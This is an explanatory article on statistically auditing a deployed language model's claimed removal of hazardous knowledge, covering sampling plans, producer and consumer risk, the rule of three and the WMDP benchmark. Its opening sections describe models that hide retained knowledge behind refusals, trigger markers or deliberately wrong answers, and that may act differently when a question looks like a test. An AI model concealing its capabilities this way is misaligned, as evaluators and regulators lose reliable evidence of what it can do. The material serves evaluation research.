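# Statistical auditing of whether a deployed AI model has lost hazardous capabilities

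## What an outside auditor is asked to certify

A statistical audit checks the claim that a language model now in use has lost some class of dangerous knowledge, such as the parts of virology that would help someone make a weapon. The auditor asks the model a sample of questions and uses the answers to infer how it would respond to questions that weren't asked. The audit borrows its mathematics from manufacturers, who have long accepted or rejected whole shipments based on a tested sample.

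Suppose a developer serves a model through an online interface and tells a regulator that the model no longer has hazardous virology knowledge. The regulator hires an outside auditor to check the claim. The auditor gets an account, money for 3,000 questions and a deadline, and at the end must write "pass" or "fail".

The auditor has query-only access, which most of the literature calls black-box access. The auditor can send inputs and read outputs, but can't see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) found that recent audits of leading systems relied mainly on black-box access, and argues that it allows far less scrutiny than access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models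 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of testing only the public product. The provider's safety filters can hide what the underlying model could do, and rate limits on queries can keep the sample too small to support a conclusion.

The audit is hypothetical, but developers do make claims of this kind. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weights model, in which the company says "we filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the same article, the researcher Stella Biderman complains that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. An outsider who cannot inspect the training can do little except put questions to the trained model.

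### Two routes to the same claim

A developer can remove chosen knowledge from a trained model or leave it out of the training data. Removal, called unlearning, changes the model so that it no longer holds or shows that knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Leaving knowledge out requires filtering the data before training. Anthropic, for example, ran a classifier over every document in a training set, dropped those that scored as too harmful, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a two-stage filter. The first stage checked documents against a list of suspect terms and approved over 90 percent of them without further review, and a trained classifier then examined the rest.

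Neither route proves that the knowledge is gone. After filtering, a model can still learn some of what was removed from related material that remains. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models without any viral proteins. As the filtered models grew, they still improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, about a third as much as unfiltered models did.

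The word "unlearning" is used for several different claims. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for deleting a precisely specified set of training records, so that the result is statistically indistinguishable from a model retrained without them. Researchers also use it for making certain outputs less likely, scrambling internal representations, overwriting facts, training refusals and putting filters around an unchanged model, all of which offer weaker guarantees. Developers who say they have removed hazardous knowledge can seldom name the exact records the model learned it from, so an auditor will usually encounter the broader sense. The developer's own scores may not help much either, because none of the standard measures of unlearning gives a user direct, verifiable evidence of deletion, according to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026).

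### Four states behind one clean result

Suppose that the auditor asks all 3,000 questions and gets nothing dangerous back. At least four states of the model would explain it.

| State of the knowledge | Typical answer to an ordinary question | What could bring the knowledge out |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A wrong guess, or "I don't know" | Only teaching it to the model |
| Present but hard to reach | Usually wrong or incoherent, now and then right | Rewording, another language, repeated tries, a little further training |
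| Present, and the model refuses | A refusal | A way around the refusal, or a switch that the provider holds |
| Present, and the model gives deliberately wrong answers | A plausible wrong answer | A password, a trigger, or conditions under which the model answers straight |

An auditor cannot tell from a refusal whether a model has lost a capability. A model trained to refuse virology questions will refuse them whether or not it could have answered. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that openly relies on this. Its models keep the hazardous knowledge but use it only when a special marker opens the model's turn. Only the provider's software can write that marker there. A user who pastes it into a question gets a refusal, so the knowledge cannot be reached from an ordinary account.

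Deliberate wrong answers are even harder to detect. As Dingeto (2026) points out in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, a model that is concealing what it knows can make the same mistake as one that has nothing to conceal. Dingeto's method for telling them apart requires reading the model's activations, which the auditor with an account and a budget cannot do. The audit can also miss knowledge that is hard to reach. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports models that passed behavioural checks but still held "residual knowledge" internally.

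A bad answer, or leak, is one that shows the supposedly removed knowledge by a criterion fixed before the audit. If leaks turn up more often than lucky guessing would produce, the knowledge is not absent. If no leaks turn up, all four states remain possible, and counting leaks alone cannot show which one is true.

Whether the auditor needs to distinguish refusal from removal depends on the regulator's concern. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities a model exposes to its users from its underlying capabilities. If the regulator is worried about what the public can get through the interface, refusals are acceptable, provided they hold. They are not enough if the worry is theft of the weights, because a thief can strip them out and may recover weakly removed knowledge with a little further training. A query-only audit addresses the first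 concern much more than the second, and the model's answers alone are not enough evidence for an auditor to certify that the knowledge has been removed.

### What to settle before the first question

The auditor can hope to estimate the leak rate, the probability that a question drawn from the hazard domain produces a leak. The hazard domain is the defined population of questions about which the developer claims the model has lost knowledge. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on a tool for verifying language models, defines risk similarly, as the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution counts as risky.

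This rate depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that it can change while the model stays the same if the tester changes how answers are elicited or scored, which threat the test represents, or how the sample is obtained. The auditor therefore has to settle the hazard domain, how to draw questions from it, the settings, the leak criterion, the model version and the decision rule in advance.

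Somebody has to choose the boundary of the hazard domain, because no technical fact determines it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should "forget" weapon-making must lose only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Dividing the domain into subjects also helps, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) give the example of a model that predicts people's incomes, where age seemed only moderately influential overall but dominated the predictions for people under 40. Similarly, a model could reveal nothing hazardous on nine subjects and answer freely on the tenth.

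The auditor must next decide how to draw questions. They might be sampled at random from a large written pool or generated by a set procedure, and they may or may not include other languages, indirect wording and outright attacks. According to *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, most unlearning papers never state which kinds of question their claims should hold for. *Position* used only plain English questions on the stated topic and still drew out "unlearned" information.

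The settings include the hidden instructions that the provider places before every conversation, the tools the model may use, any filters on inputs and outputs, and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. The amount of randomness matters. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that sampling answers at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, recovered most or all of the information that leading unlearning methods had supposedly removed.

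A leak criterion sets how much of an answer must be right, and how specific it must be, to count as a leak. It must also define the unit of counting. Kaur's example is the published documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports 4 flagged cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted flagged prompts rather than flagged responses. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a response was bad, which is what a user would want to know.

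A version name may not identify exactly which model is being certified. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when a provider compresses the model to 4-bit numbers, a common way of making it cheaper to run. The deployed system may also consult stored documents or remember past conversations. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that removal from the model alone does not establish removal from the system around it. A certificate should therefore name the served configuration and the dates of testing, and it lapses when the provider changes the model or the system around it.

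The last item is the decision rule. The simplest is a sampling plan, written (n, c), in which the auditor asks n questions and passes the model if at most c answers are leaks. The auditor has to write down n and c beforehand, because an auditor who could choose c after seeing the results could pass any model.

### Why "no harmful answers were seen" is not yet a finding

The sentence leaves out how many questions the testers asked. Kaur uses the example of 520 questions, the size of a widely used public set of harmful prompts called AdvBench. If the true leak rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of that size will find no leaks 59 percent of the time. Finding zero leaks in 520 questions shows, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. The same calculation for our auditor's 3,000 questions gives a ceiling of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that receives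 a million such questions a year could leak a thousand times.

A clean result on one population of questions places no limit on the leak rate in another unless something links the two. The model might leak only on a kind of question that is rare in the test but common in real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because most real users are not trying to extract anything dangerous and a good attack set *should* look unlike their traffic. As Kaur acknowledges, no large public collection of genuine attacks exists, so nobody knows how well the test sets represent what real attackers ask.

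Both omissions are easy to fix, so it is odd that they are so common. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact number of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### Two errors and who pays for them

Even a well-designed audit can reach the wrong result by chance. It can fail a sound model if the sample happens to include the few questions on which the model still shows hazardous capabilities, or pass an unsound model if the sample happens to miss such questions.

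The auditor defines "sound" and "unsound" by picking two leak rates. The acceptable rate, p0, is low enough that the model should pass, and the rejectable rate, p1, is high enough that it should fail. The producer's risk is the probability that a model at the acceptable rate fails the audit. The consumer's risk is the probability that a model at the rejectable rate passes. For a fixed number of questions, a stricter pass line lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's, so the auditor needs more questions to lower both.

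When a model wrongly fails the audit, the developer loses time and money, and customers go without a useful model. Frequent wrongful failures also weaken the audit itself, since a developer who did the work properly and still failed has less reason to do it again. When a model wrongly passes, the public bears the risk, including people who have never used the model, and the certificate gives everyone a reason to stop looking for the problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), on experiments that measure how far AI helps people do harm, argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm and that researchers should size their studies accordingly. It also warns against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A small study can easily miss a real difference. A pass should therefore require evidence that the harm lies below a limit set beforehand.

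The auditor and the regulator have to agree on how much worse a wrongful pass is than a wrongful fail before they can choose n and c. This is a judgement about the hazard, and they cannot derive it from statistics.

### Three assumptions under the arithmetic

The usual calculations turn a count of leaks into a statement about the leak rate only if three things hold.

The sample has to represent the hazard domain. Auditors cannot assume it does, especially when they would rather not write down the most dangerous questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) offers one way to check. It introduced a public set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. It found that two models had similar accuracy on the public and private questions, both before and after unlearning. That is reassuring, but only about those two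 models and that one method. An unlearning method tuned more closely to the public questions could lower accuracy on them without lowering it as much on the private ones.

The answers also have to be independent, meaning that once the leak rate is known, one answer gives no clue to whether the next will leak. Test writers often write many variants of a few templates, and whether the model leaks on one variant will probably match whether it leaks on the others. Three thousand questions built from a hundred templates therefore provide less information than three thousand independent questions.

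Finally, the model has to answer the auditor as it answers everyone else, which is the easiest of the three requirements to overlook. It may fail because the answers reach the auditor through the provider under audit, and because the model itself may respond differently to a question that looks like a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query-only access as the least an auditor should get, partly on the ground that its results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That is nearly right for an honest provider with one system and one kind of customer.

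The assumption can also fail without bad faith. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. During those months, an auditor with a public account could have asked every question on the list without learning how the model answered the contractors.

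## Theory of fixed-size sampling plans and their two error risks

We assume for now that the questions represent the hazard domain, that the answers are independent, and that the model responds to the auditor as it would to any other user. The auditor must still decide how many questions to ask and how many leaks to allow, a decision manufacturers also faced about a century ago.

### From bullets to answers

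A factory that buys parts by the thousand often can't afford to check each one. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories proposed checking a random sample and accepting or rejecting the whole shipment, or "lot", on the result. They wanted to protect the buyer from defective lots at the lowest inspection cost. The US military applied the idea to bullets during the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards agency. Test-firing uses up a bullet, so the military couldn't test every one, but testing none would have risked sending duds into battle.

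The wartime plans grew into a military standard, which *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces back to Bell Laboratories. After the military withdrew the standard, civilian bodies continued it as the American standard Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859 series (Quality Magazine, 2026). The newest edition of the ISO series' main part, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), replaces the 1999 edition.

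In a model audit, the lot is every question in the hazard domain, each paired with one model version's answer. Each pair is an item, and a defective item is a leak. The auditor samples because nobody can ask every question in the domain, not because testing uses up the items, as it did for the army.

The ready-made ISO tables are a poor fit, though, because ISO intends them for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. If quality slips, the inspector switches to stricter sampling for later lots, and much of the buyer's protection comes from that switch. An auditor certifying a single model version has one lot and may never see another, so the auditor needs a custom plan that starts from the two error risks. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes such plans for isolated lots.

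### The chance of passing

Let p be the leak rate. A single question produces no leak with probability 1 − p, so n independent questions produce none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get the probability of exactly d leaks, take one particular arrangement of d leaks and n − d clean answers, which has probability pᵈ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and multiply by the number of possible arrangements, C(n, d). Under the sampling plan (n, c) the model passes with c leaks or fewer, so the auditor adds up the terms from zero to c:

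P(pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1) p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, c) pᶜ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

This is the binomial sum that NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives for factory lots.

Suppose the regulator sets the acceptable rate p0 at 0.1 percent and the rejectable rate p1 at 1 percent, and wants a consumer's risk of at most 5 percent. The simplest rule passes a model only if none of its n sampled responses is hazardous. A model at the rejectable rate then passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at n = 299, where it is 4.95 percent.

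An auditor who allows one leak must ask more questions to keep the same protection. With 473 questions, a model that leaks 1 percent of the time shows no leaks in 0.86 percent of audits and exactly one in 4.12 percent, so the consumer's risk is 4.98 percent. Allowing two leaks takes 628 questions, also for a risk of 4.98 percent. Both risks are slightly below 5 percent because questions and leaks come in whole numbers.

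The binomial sum assumes that the auditor draws each question afresh, from a generator or a very large pool. For isolated lots of known size, *Visualising and Assessing Acceptance Sampling Plans* (Kiermeier, 2008) uses the hypergeometric formula instead. The difference is modest here. If the whole domain were a pool of 1,000 written questions, 10 of which always leaked, the auditor would need 258 clean answers instead of the 299 the binomial formula requires. Using the binomial formula would therefore add 41 questions without weakening the public's protection.

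### The operating characteristic curve

The operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing against the true leak rate. It starts at 100 percent for a model that never leaks and falls towards zero as the rate rises. The table gives points on each of the three plans' curves.

| True leak rate | Passes under (299, 0) | Passes under (473, 1) | Passes under (628, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
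| 0.01% | 97.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 86.1% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% (acceptable) | 74.1% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| 0.2% | 55.0% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 31.5% | 39.2% |
| 1% (rejectable) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The auditor chose n so that all three curves pass through nearly the same point at 1 percent, but they differ elsewhere. At the acceptable rate, the producer's risk is 25.9 percent for (299, 0), 8.2 percent for (473, 1) and 2.6 percent for (628, 2).

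The regulator determines a plan by choosing two points on the curve. One protects the public (a model at 1 percent may pass at most 5 percent of the time), and the other protects the developer (a model at 0.1 percent must pass at least, say, 95 percent of the time). NIST writes these requirements as a pair of equations in n and c that cannot be solved directly by algebra. Kiermeier's software instead starts with a sample of one item and adds more until some value of c satisfies both. Here it would stop at (628, 2). The (473, 1) plan misses the developer's requirement by about three percentage points.

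The customary industrial values are 5 percent for the producer's risk and 10 percent for the consumer's, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. These values protect the supplier more than the buyer. They may suit trade in components, where a bad lot costs money and the buyer can return it, but they're a strange default for auditing for hazardous knowledge.

A plan needs a larger sample when the acceptable and rejectable defect rates are closer together. In an example from the same chapter, with a lot of 500 items and an acceptable rate of 5 percent, lowering the rejectable rate from 15 percent to 8 percent raises the sample from 51 items to 226. Similarly, in the audit, if the regulator counted 0.5 percent as acceptable and still rejected 1 percent, holding both risks to 5 percent would take more than the 3,000 questions available to the auditor.

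The two error risks do not cover models whose leak rates lie between the acceptable and rejectable rates. In the table, a model that leaks 0.5 percent of the time, five times the acceptable rate, passes 22 to 39 percent of audits. It passes more often under the plans that are less likely to reject acceptable models. A regulator who would be alarmed by a certified model that leaked at 0.5 percent has set the rejectable rate too high.

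### Which error is type I

A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis (the claim a test starts from), and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. In factory inspection, the null hypothesis is usually that the lot is good, so NIST labels the producer's risk type I and the consumer's risk type II.

A safety audit should start from the opposite claim, that the capability is still there, and reject it only if test results from the developer's model contradict it. This swaps the meanings of type I and type II errors. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to certify language models. Its null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, so a type I error means certifying an unreliable model, and a type II error means failing to certify a reliable one.

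The binomial calculation is the same whichever hypothesis is the null, but the choice of null determines whether a weak test favours passing or failing the model. Suppose an auditor asks 50 questions and sees no leaks. If the null is that the capability is gone, the auditor has no reason to reject it and passes the model, although a model that leaks 1 percent of the time would also show no leaks in 61 percent of such tests. If the null is that the capability remains, the auditor can't pass any model on 50 questions, because even a plan that allows no leaks has a consumer's risk above 5 percent at that leak rate.

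Standards do not use the labels "type I" and "type II" consistently. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), a separate standard written partly for financial auditors, uses the same hypothesis as factory inspection, that the proportion of bad items does not exceed a set tolerance. Wrongful acceptance would ordinarily be a type II error under that hypothesis, but the standard calls it the type I risk. The names "producer's risk" and "consumer's risk" avoid this confusion because they identify who is harmed by each error.

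### Why the zero-failure plan is hard on sound models

Auditors and regulators like the rule "any leak fails" because it takes the fewest questions and no official has to explain why a certified model produced dangerous output during its audit. But about one in four models that leak at the acceptable rate fail under this rule.

A developer who wants a 95 percent chance of passing the (299, 0) plan needs a true leak rate of about 0.017 percent, or 1 in 5,800, which is nearly sixty times lower than the rate the audit is supposed to catch. Under (628, 2), a rate of 0.13 percent is enough. In practice, developers must meet a much tougher standard under the zero-failure plan than the one the regulator announced.

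Even a model that has really lost the knowledge can fail the audit, because the leak criterion sometimes counts a leak where there is none. Models sometimes guess right, which the auditor allows for when setting the pass line, and graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a clean model has an apparent leak rate of 0.1 percent, and a quarter of such models would fail.

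Asking more questions while still allowing no leaks makes the plan worse, because more acceptable models fail. If our auditor used all 3,000 questions under this rule, 95 percent of models at the acceptable rate would fail. The extra questions would lower the consumer's risk, but that risk was already low. Allowing up to ten leaks in the same 3,000 questions brings both risks below one in a thousand.

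Wrongful failures also harm the public. The developer of a sound model that failed will ask for another audit, and the regulator can't grant retests only to sound models, since nobody knows which they are. If every developer may try (299, 0) twice, a model at the rejectable rate passes almost 10 percent of the time. Lowering the producer's risk removes much of the pressure for retests.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

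NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is meant to decide about a lot, not to estimate its quality. A regulator will also want an estimate, which the same binomial sum can provide. After seeing k leaks in n questions, the auditor finds the leak rate at which k or fewer leaks would occur exactly 5 percent of the time. That rate is the one-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson upper bound. At any higher rate, k or fewer leaks would be even less likely.

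When a test finds no leaks, the bound is 1 minus the nth root of 0.05, or 0.997 percent for 299 questions. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which states that after n clean answers, the leak rate is probably no higher than 3 in n. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A two-sided interval splits the 5 percent between its two ends, so its upper end is closer to 3.7/n. A certificate should therefore state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

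Under each of the three plans, the model passes exactly when its upper bound is below 1 percent. The regulator learns more from the bound than from the verdict. One leak in 299 questions gives an upper bound of 1.58 percent, so the model fails, but by less than the regulator might assume from the verdict alone. In 3,000 questions, one leak raises the bound from 0.10 percent to 0.16 percent, two leaks raise it to 0.21 percent and five to 0.35 percent.

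Detecting rarer leaks requires proportionally larger samples. In every row of the table below, the acceptable rate is a tenth of the rejectable rate and the consumer's risk is 5 percent. The producer's risk therefore stays at about 26 percent in the middle column and about 3 percent in the last.

| Rejectable leak rate | Questions needed, no leaks allowed | Questions needed, two leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|
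| 1% | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 62,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 629,578 |

With 3,000 questions, the auditor can barely certify that the rate is below 0.1 percent, and the rule for doing so fails a quarter of models whose true rate is 0.01 percent. Reducing these false failures to an acceptable level would take more than twice as many questions. Certifying a rate below 1 percent takes far fewer than 3,000 questions, and the auditor will need the spare ones when answers are correlated, because each question then provides less information.

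### How low the rejectable rate has to be

A leak rate is the probability of a leak on a single question, but people who want dangerous information can ask many. A user who asks 1,000 independent questions of a model with the acceptable leak rate of 0.1 percent has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one leak. Whether this matters depends on how useful one leak is. A leaked answer may be useless on its own, or it may answer the question that has held someone up for months.

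*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what an evaluator can conclude when every test attempt fails and the danger lies in completing a chain of steps. The paper considers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks themselves, but its reasoning also applies to someone assembling a recipe from separate answers. In its example, the evaluator starts an agent ten times at each step of a four-step task, and all forty attempts fail. The evaluator then wants to claim, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent.

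The number of attempts the claim covers depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the claim holds for up to 169 attempts, counting every try at a single step. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, the same forty failures support the claim for only 10 attempts. A person collecting answers from a chatbot is closer to the second case, because they keep their correct answers even when the next one is wrong.

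The calculation also requires that success rates measured from the evaluator's prepared starting points are at least as high as those in real use, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the audit doesn't test it. The assumption might fail if a skilled user builds up context over a long conversation.

The auditor should therefore base p1 on a misuse scenario that specifies how many questions a determined user could ask, how many correct answers they would need, and whether they could recognise a correct one. Such a scenario could easily require a p1 far below 0.1 percent. As p1 falls, the required sample eventually becomes too large for anyone to collect.

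### Kaur's limit on what a clean result can show

Across many audits, at most 5 percent of 95 percent confidence bounds will fall below the true rate. The probability that a model which has passed is sound also depends on what share of the submitted models are unsound, so it need not be 95 percent. Suppose every submitted model leaks at either 0.1 or 1 percent, and the auditor uses the (299, 0) plan. If half the submitted models leak at 1 percent, about 6 percent of the certified models will too. That share rises to 38 percent if nine in ten submitted models leak at 1 percent.

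Kaur therefore measures a result by how far it should move a reader's belief. The reader starts with prior odds that the model is at the elevated rate p1 and not at the acceptable rate p0. The result multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at p1 divided by its probability at p0. For a clean sheet of n questions the ratio is

[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]ⁿ

The further below 1 this ratio is, the stronger the evidence of safety. In our example, 299 clean answers give 0.0495/0.741, or about 0.067, which cuts the odds that the model is unsound by a factor of 15.

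For rare leaks, the ratio is close to e to the power −n(p1 − p0), where n(p1 − p0) is the expected number of additional leaks from the worse model. A clean result is persuasive only if the worse model would probably have leaked at least once. Kaur's example compares leak rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent over 520 questions, where the worse model would produce only about a quarter of a leak more on average. The ratio is 0.77, so a clean result barely changes the odds.

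Turned around, the formula gives the lowest elevated rate that a given budget can say anything useful about. Let r be p0 divided by p1, and let τ be the likelihood ratio that the reader demands. For a budget of N questions the lowest rate is approximately

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur assumes that testers can feasibly ask at most 100,000 questions and sets both r and τ to 0.5. This gives a cutoff leak rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. If a kind of leak is rarer than that, finding no leaks in 100,000 questions is not enough to reach the threshold, however varied the questions are. Kaur concludes that for such categories testers should look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for bigger question sets.

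The lowest rate depends heavily on the settings. With τ at 0.5, a clean result only has to halve the odds, which is a weak requirement for a safety certificate. If the result must cut them a hundredfold, the lowest rate rises to about 9 in 100,000. Setting r to 0.5, however, raises the rate, because the test must then separate a model from one that is only twice as good. With the tenfold gap of our example and τ still at 0.5, the lowest rate drops to about 0.8 in 100,000. All these answers lie within roughly a factor of twelve, so Kaur's general point holds, but the figure of 1.4 shouldn't be quoted without its settings.

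The limit also applies to one scoring rule at a time. A broader leak criterion, which counts partial or borderline answers, makes leaks more common and can lift a category back above the limit. Kaur presents this as the only option that doesn't require more questions. However, if the auditor chose the rejectable rate for complete, usable answers, it has to be reset for the broader kind, which requires knowing how the two are related.

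### Letting the cost of errors set the threshold

Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model is unsafe, after the test, are no more than 1/L. Since those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the result must have a ratio of at most

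τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

A regulator who considers a wrongful release 100 times worse than a wrongful delay and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01. At Kaur's setting of r = 0.5, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean answers for an elevated rate of 1 percent, 9,204 for 0.1 percent and 92,097 for 0.01 percent. With the wider gap in our example, 509 clean answers are enough at 1 percent.

Under the (628, 2) plan, a model passes with zero, one or two leaks. By this rule, zero leaks cut the odds by a factor of about 290, one leak by 29, and two leaks by less than 3. The regulator with the hundred-to-one view should therefore accept only a pass with zero leaks, even though the plan has a consumer's risk of 5 percent. That 5 percent covers all passing results together, and a pass with two leaks is much weaker evidence than a pass with none. Readers can see this difference only if the certificate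 gives the number of leaks.

The zero-failure plan has the opposite fault, because it can fail a model on evidence slightly in the model's favour. A single leak in 299 questions fails the model, yet this result is about one and a half times as likely at the acceptable leak rate as at the rejectable rate. Failing the model can still be the right decision when wrongful release would be very harmful, but the developer will have reasonable grounds to complain.

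Asking more questions reduces both problems. With 3,000 answers, the hundred-to-one regulator could pass a model that leaked nine times, because a model at the rejectable rate would leak thirty times on average.

The rule needs prior odds, and the parties to an audit will disagree about them. The 299 clean answers justify release for any L up to about 15 if the regulator starts with even odds, up to about 135 with odds of nine to one in the developer's favour, and only up to 5 with odds of three to one against. A developer has an incentive to argue for favourable odds, but the regulator has to state the odds to use the formula, so critics can challenge them. An auditor can also report the likelihood ratio alone and let readers supply their own odds.

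### How much weight the argument can bear

The mathematics is elementary. Kaur claims no novelty for it and traces the underlying bound to the same 1983 paper as the rule of three. It is useful because it lets an auditor work out, before spending any money, what a clean result could establish.

According to Kaur, with 520 questions and an elevated rate of 1 percent, finding no leaks provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. Both results are evidence for the better model, as Kaur notes in the discussion of the formula, because the worse model should leak about five times and the better one two or three times. The ratio therefore compares stronger and weaker evidence of safety. With 520 questions, finding no leaks outweighs a single leak that points towards danger only when the elevated rate is between roughly 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

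The analysis also compares only two rates. A model with a rate of 0.3 percent matches neither, but the likelihood ratio will still favor one of them. The Clopper-Pearson bound avoids this problem because it considers every possible rate, so it is better for a certificate to report both figures.

A better method of questioning could get around the limit. If a skilled tester's whole campaign draws out the knowledge in 90 percent of models that have it, and produces a false success in 10 percent of those that don't, one failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean answers from a fixed list at a rate of 0.1 percent. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and no one has measured them for a real procedure. Measuring the first rate would require a positive control, a model known to have the knowledge. An auditor must also count a campaign of a hundred messages as one trial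 if each message depends on the reply to the last.

The binomial sum and everything after it depend on trials being independent, and the error can be large if they aren't. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a two-step task in which a hidden condition, fixed at the start of each campaign, determines whether every attempt in that campaign succeeds or fails. If the condition holds in 1 percent of campaigns, testing either step in a fresh campaign shows a success rate of 1 percent. Someone who assumed independence would multiply the two rates and estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task in two attempts, when the true chance is 1 in 100.

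## Theory of the pass line, from chance scores to reference models

The sampling plans above assume that a sound model almost never produces a leak. Multiple-choice tests break that assumption, because a model that knows no virology still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The auditor has to work out what an ignorant model would score and then decide how far above that score a model may land and still pass.

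### From a score to an amount of knowledge

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Rearranging gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (accuracy − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

A score of 25 percent means the model knows nothing, and a score of 30 percent means it knows about one answer in fifteen.

A small test will rarely find a significant difference from the chance score of 25 percent, so a model should not pass just because the test finds none. With 100 questions, a model has to get at least 33 right before its score is significantly above chance at the 5 percent level. A model whose true accuracy is 30 percent would fall short of that, and so pass, about seven times in ten.

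An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis, as in the safety audits described earlier. The auditor chooses a margin around chance, say five percentage points, and the model passes only if its answers rule out an accuracy outside that margin. A non-inferiority test sets a limit on only one side. The name comes from drug trials, where a company may have to show that its new drug is no more than an agreed amount worse than the old one. In the audit, the limit is on how much the audited model may outperform an ignorant one.

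Here is the calculation for an upper limit of 30 percent, with both risks set at 5 percent. A score based on n questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. A normal curve has 5 percent of its area beyond 1.645 standard deviations on one side. The pass line therefore has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 25 percent, to protect the developer, and 1.645 below 30 percent, to protect the public. Both fit into the five-point gap when

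1.645 × (√(0.25 × 0.75) + √(0.30 × 0.70)) / √n = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 860. The model passes with up to 235 correct answers, or 27.3 percent. If the auditor also wants to rule out accuracies below 20 percent, the number rises to a little under 1,000.

Narrower margins quickly become expensive.

| Highest accuracy to be ruled out | Share of answers such a model knows | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
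| 35% | 13.3% | about 225 |
| 30% | 6.7% | about 860 |
| 27.5% | 3.3% | about 3,350 |
| 25.75% | 1% | about 36,400 |

The last row shows that multiple choice is poorly suited to detecting rare knowledge. If the auditor asks for written answers and an ignorant model never leaks, 299 clean answers rule out a leak rate of 1 percent. Ruling out 1 percent of known answers on a four-option test takes over a hundred times as many questions, because the few correct answers that come from knowledge are hard to distinguish from lucky guesses. A multiple-choice audit with 3,000 questions can show that a model has lost most of its knowledge of a subject, but not that it has lost nearly all of it.

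### WMDP, the usual test

Researchers who study the removal of hazardous knowledge mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field and wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

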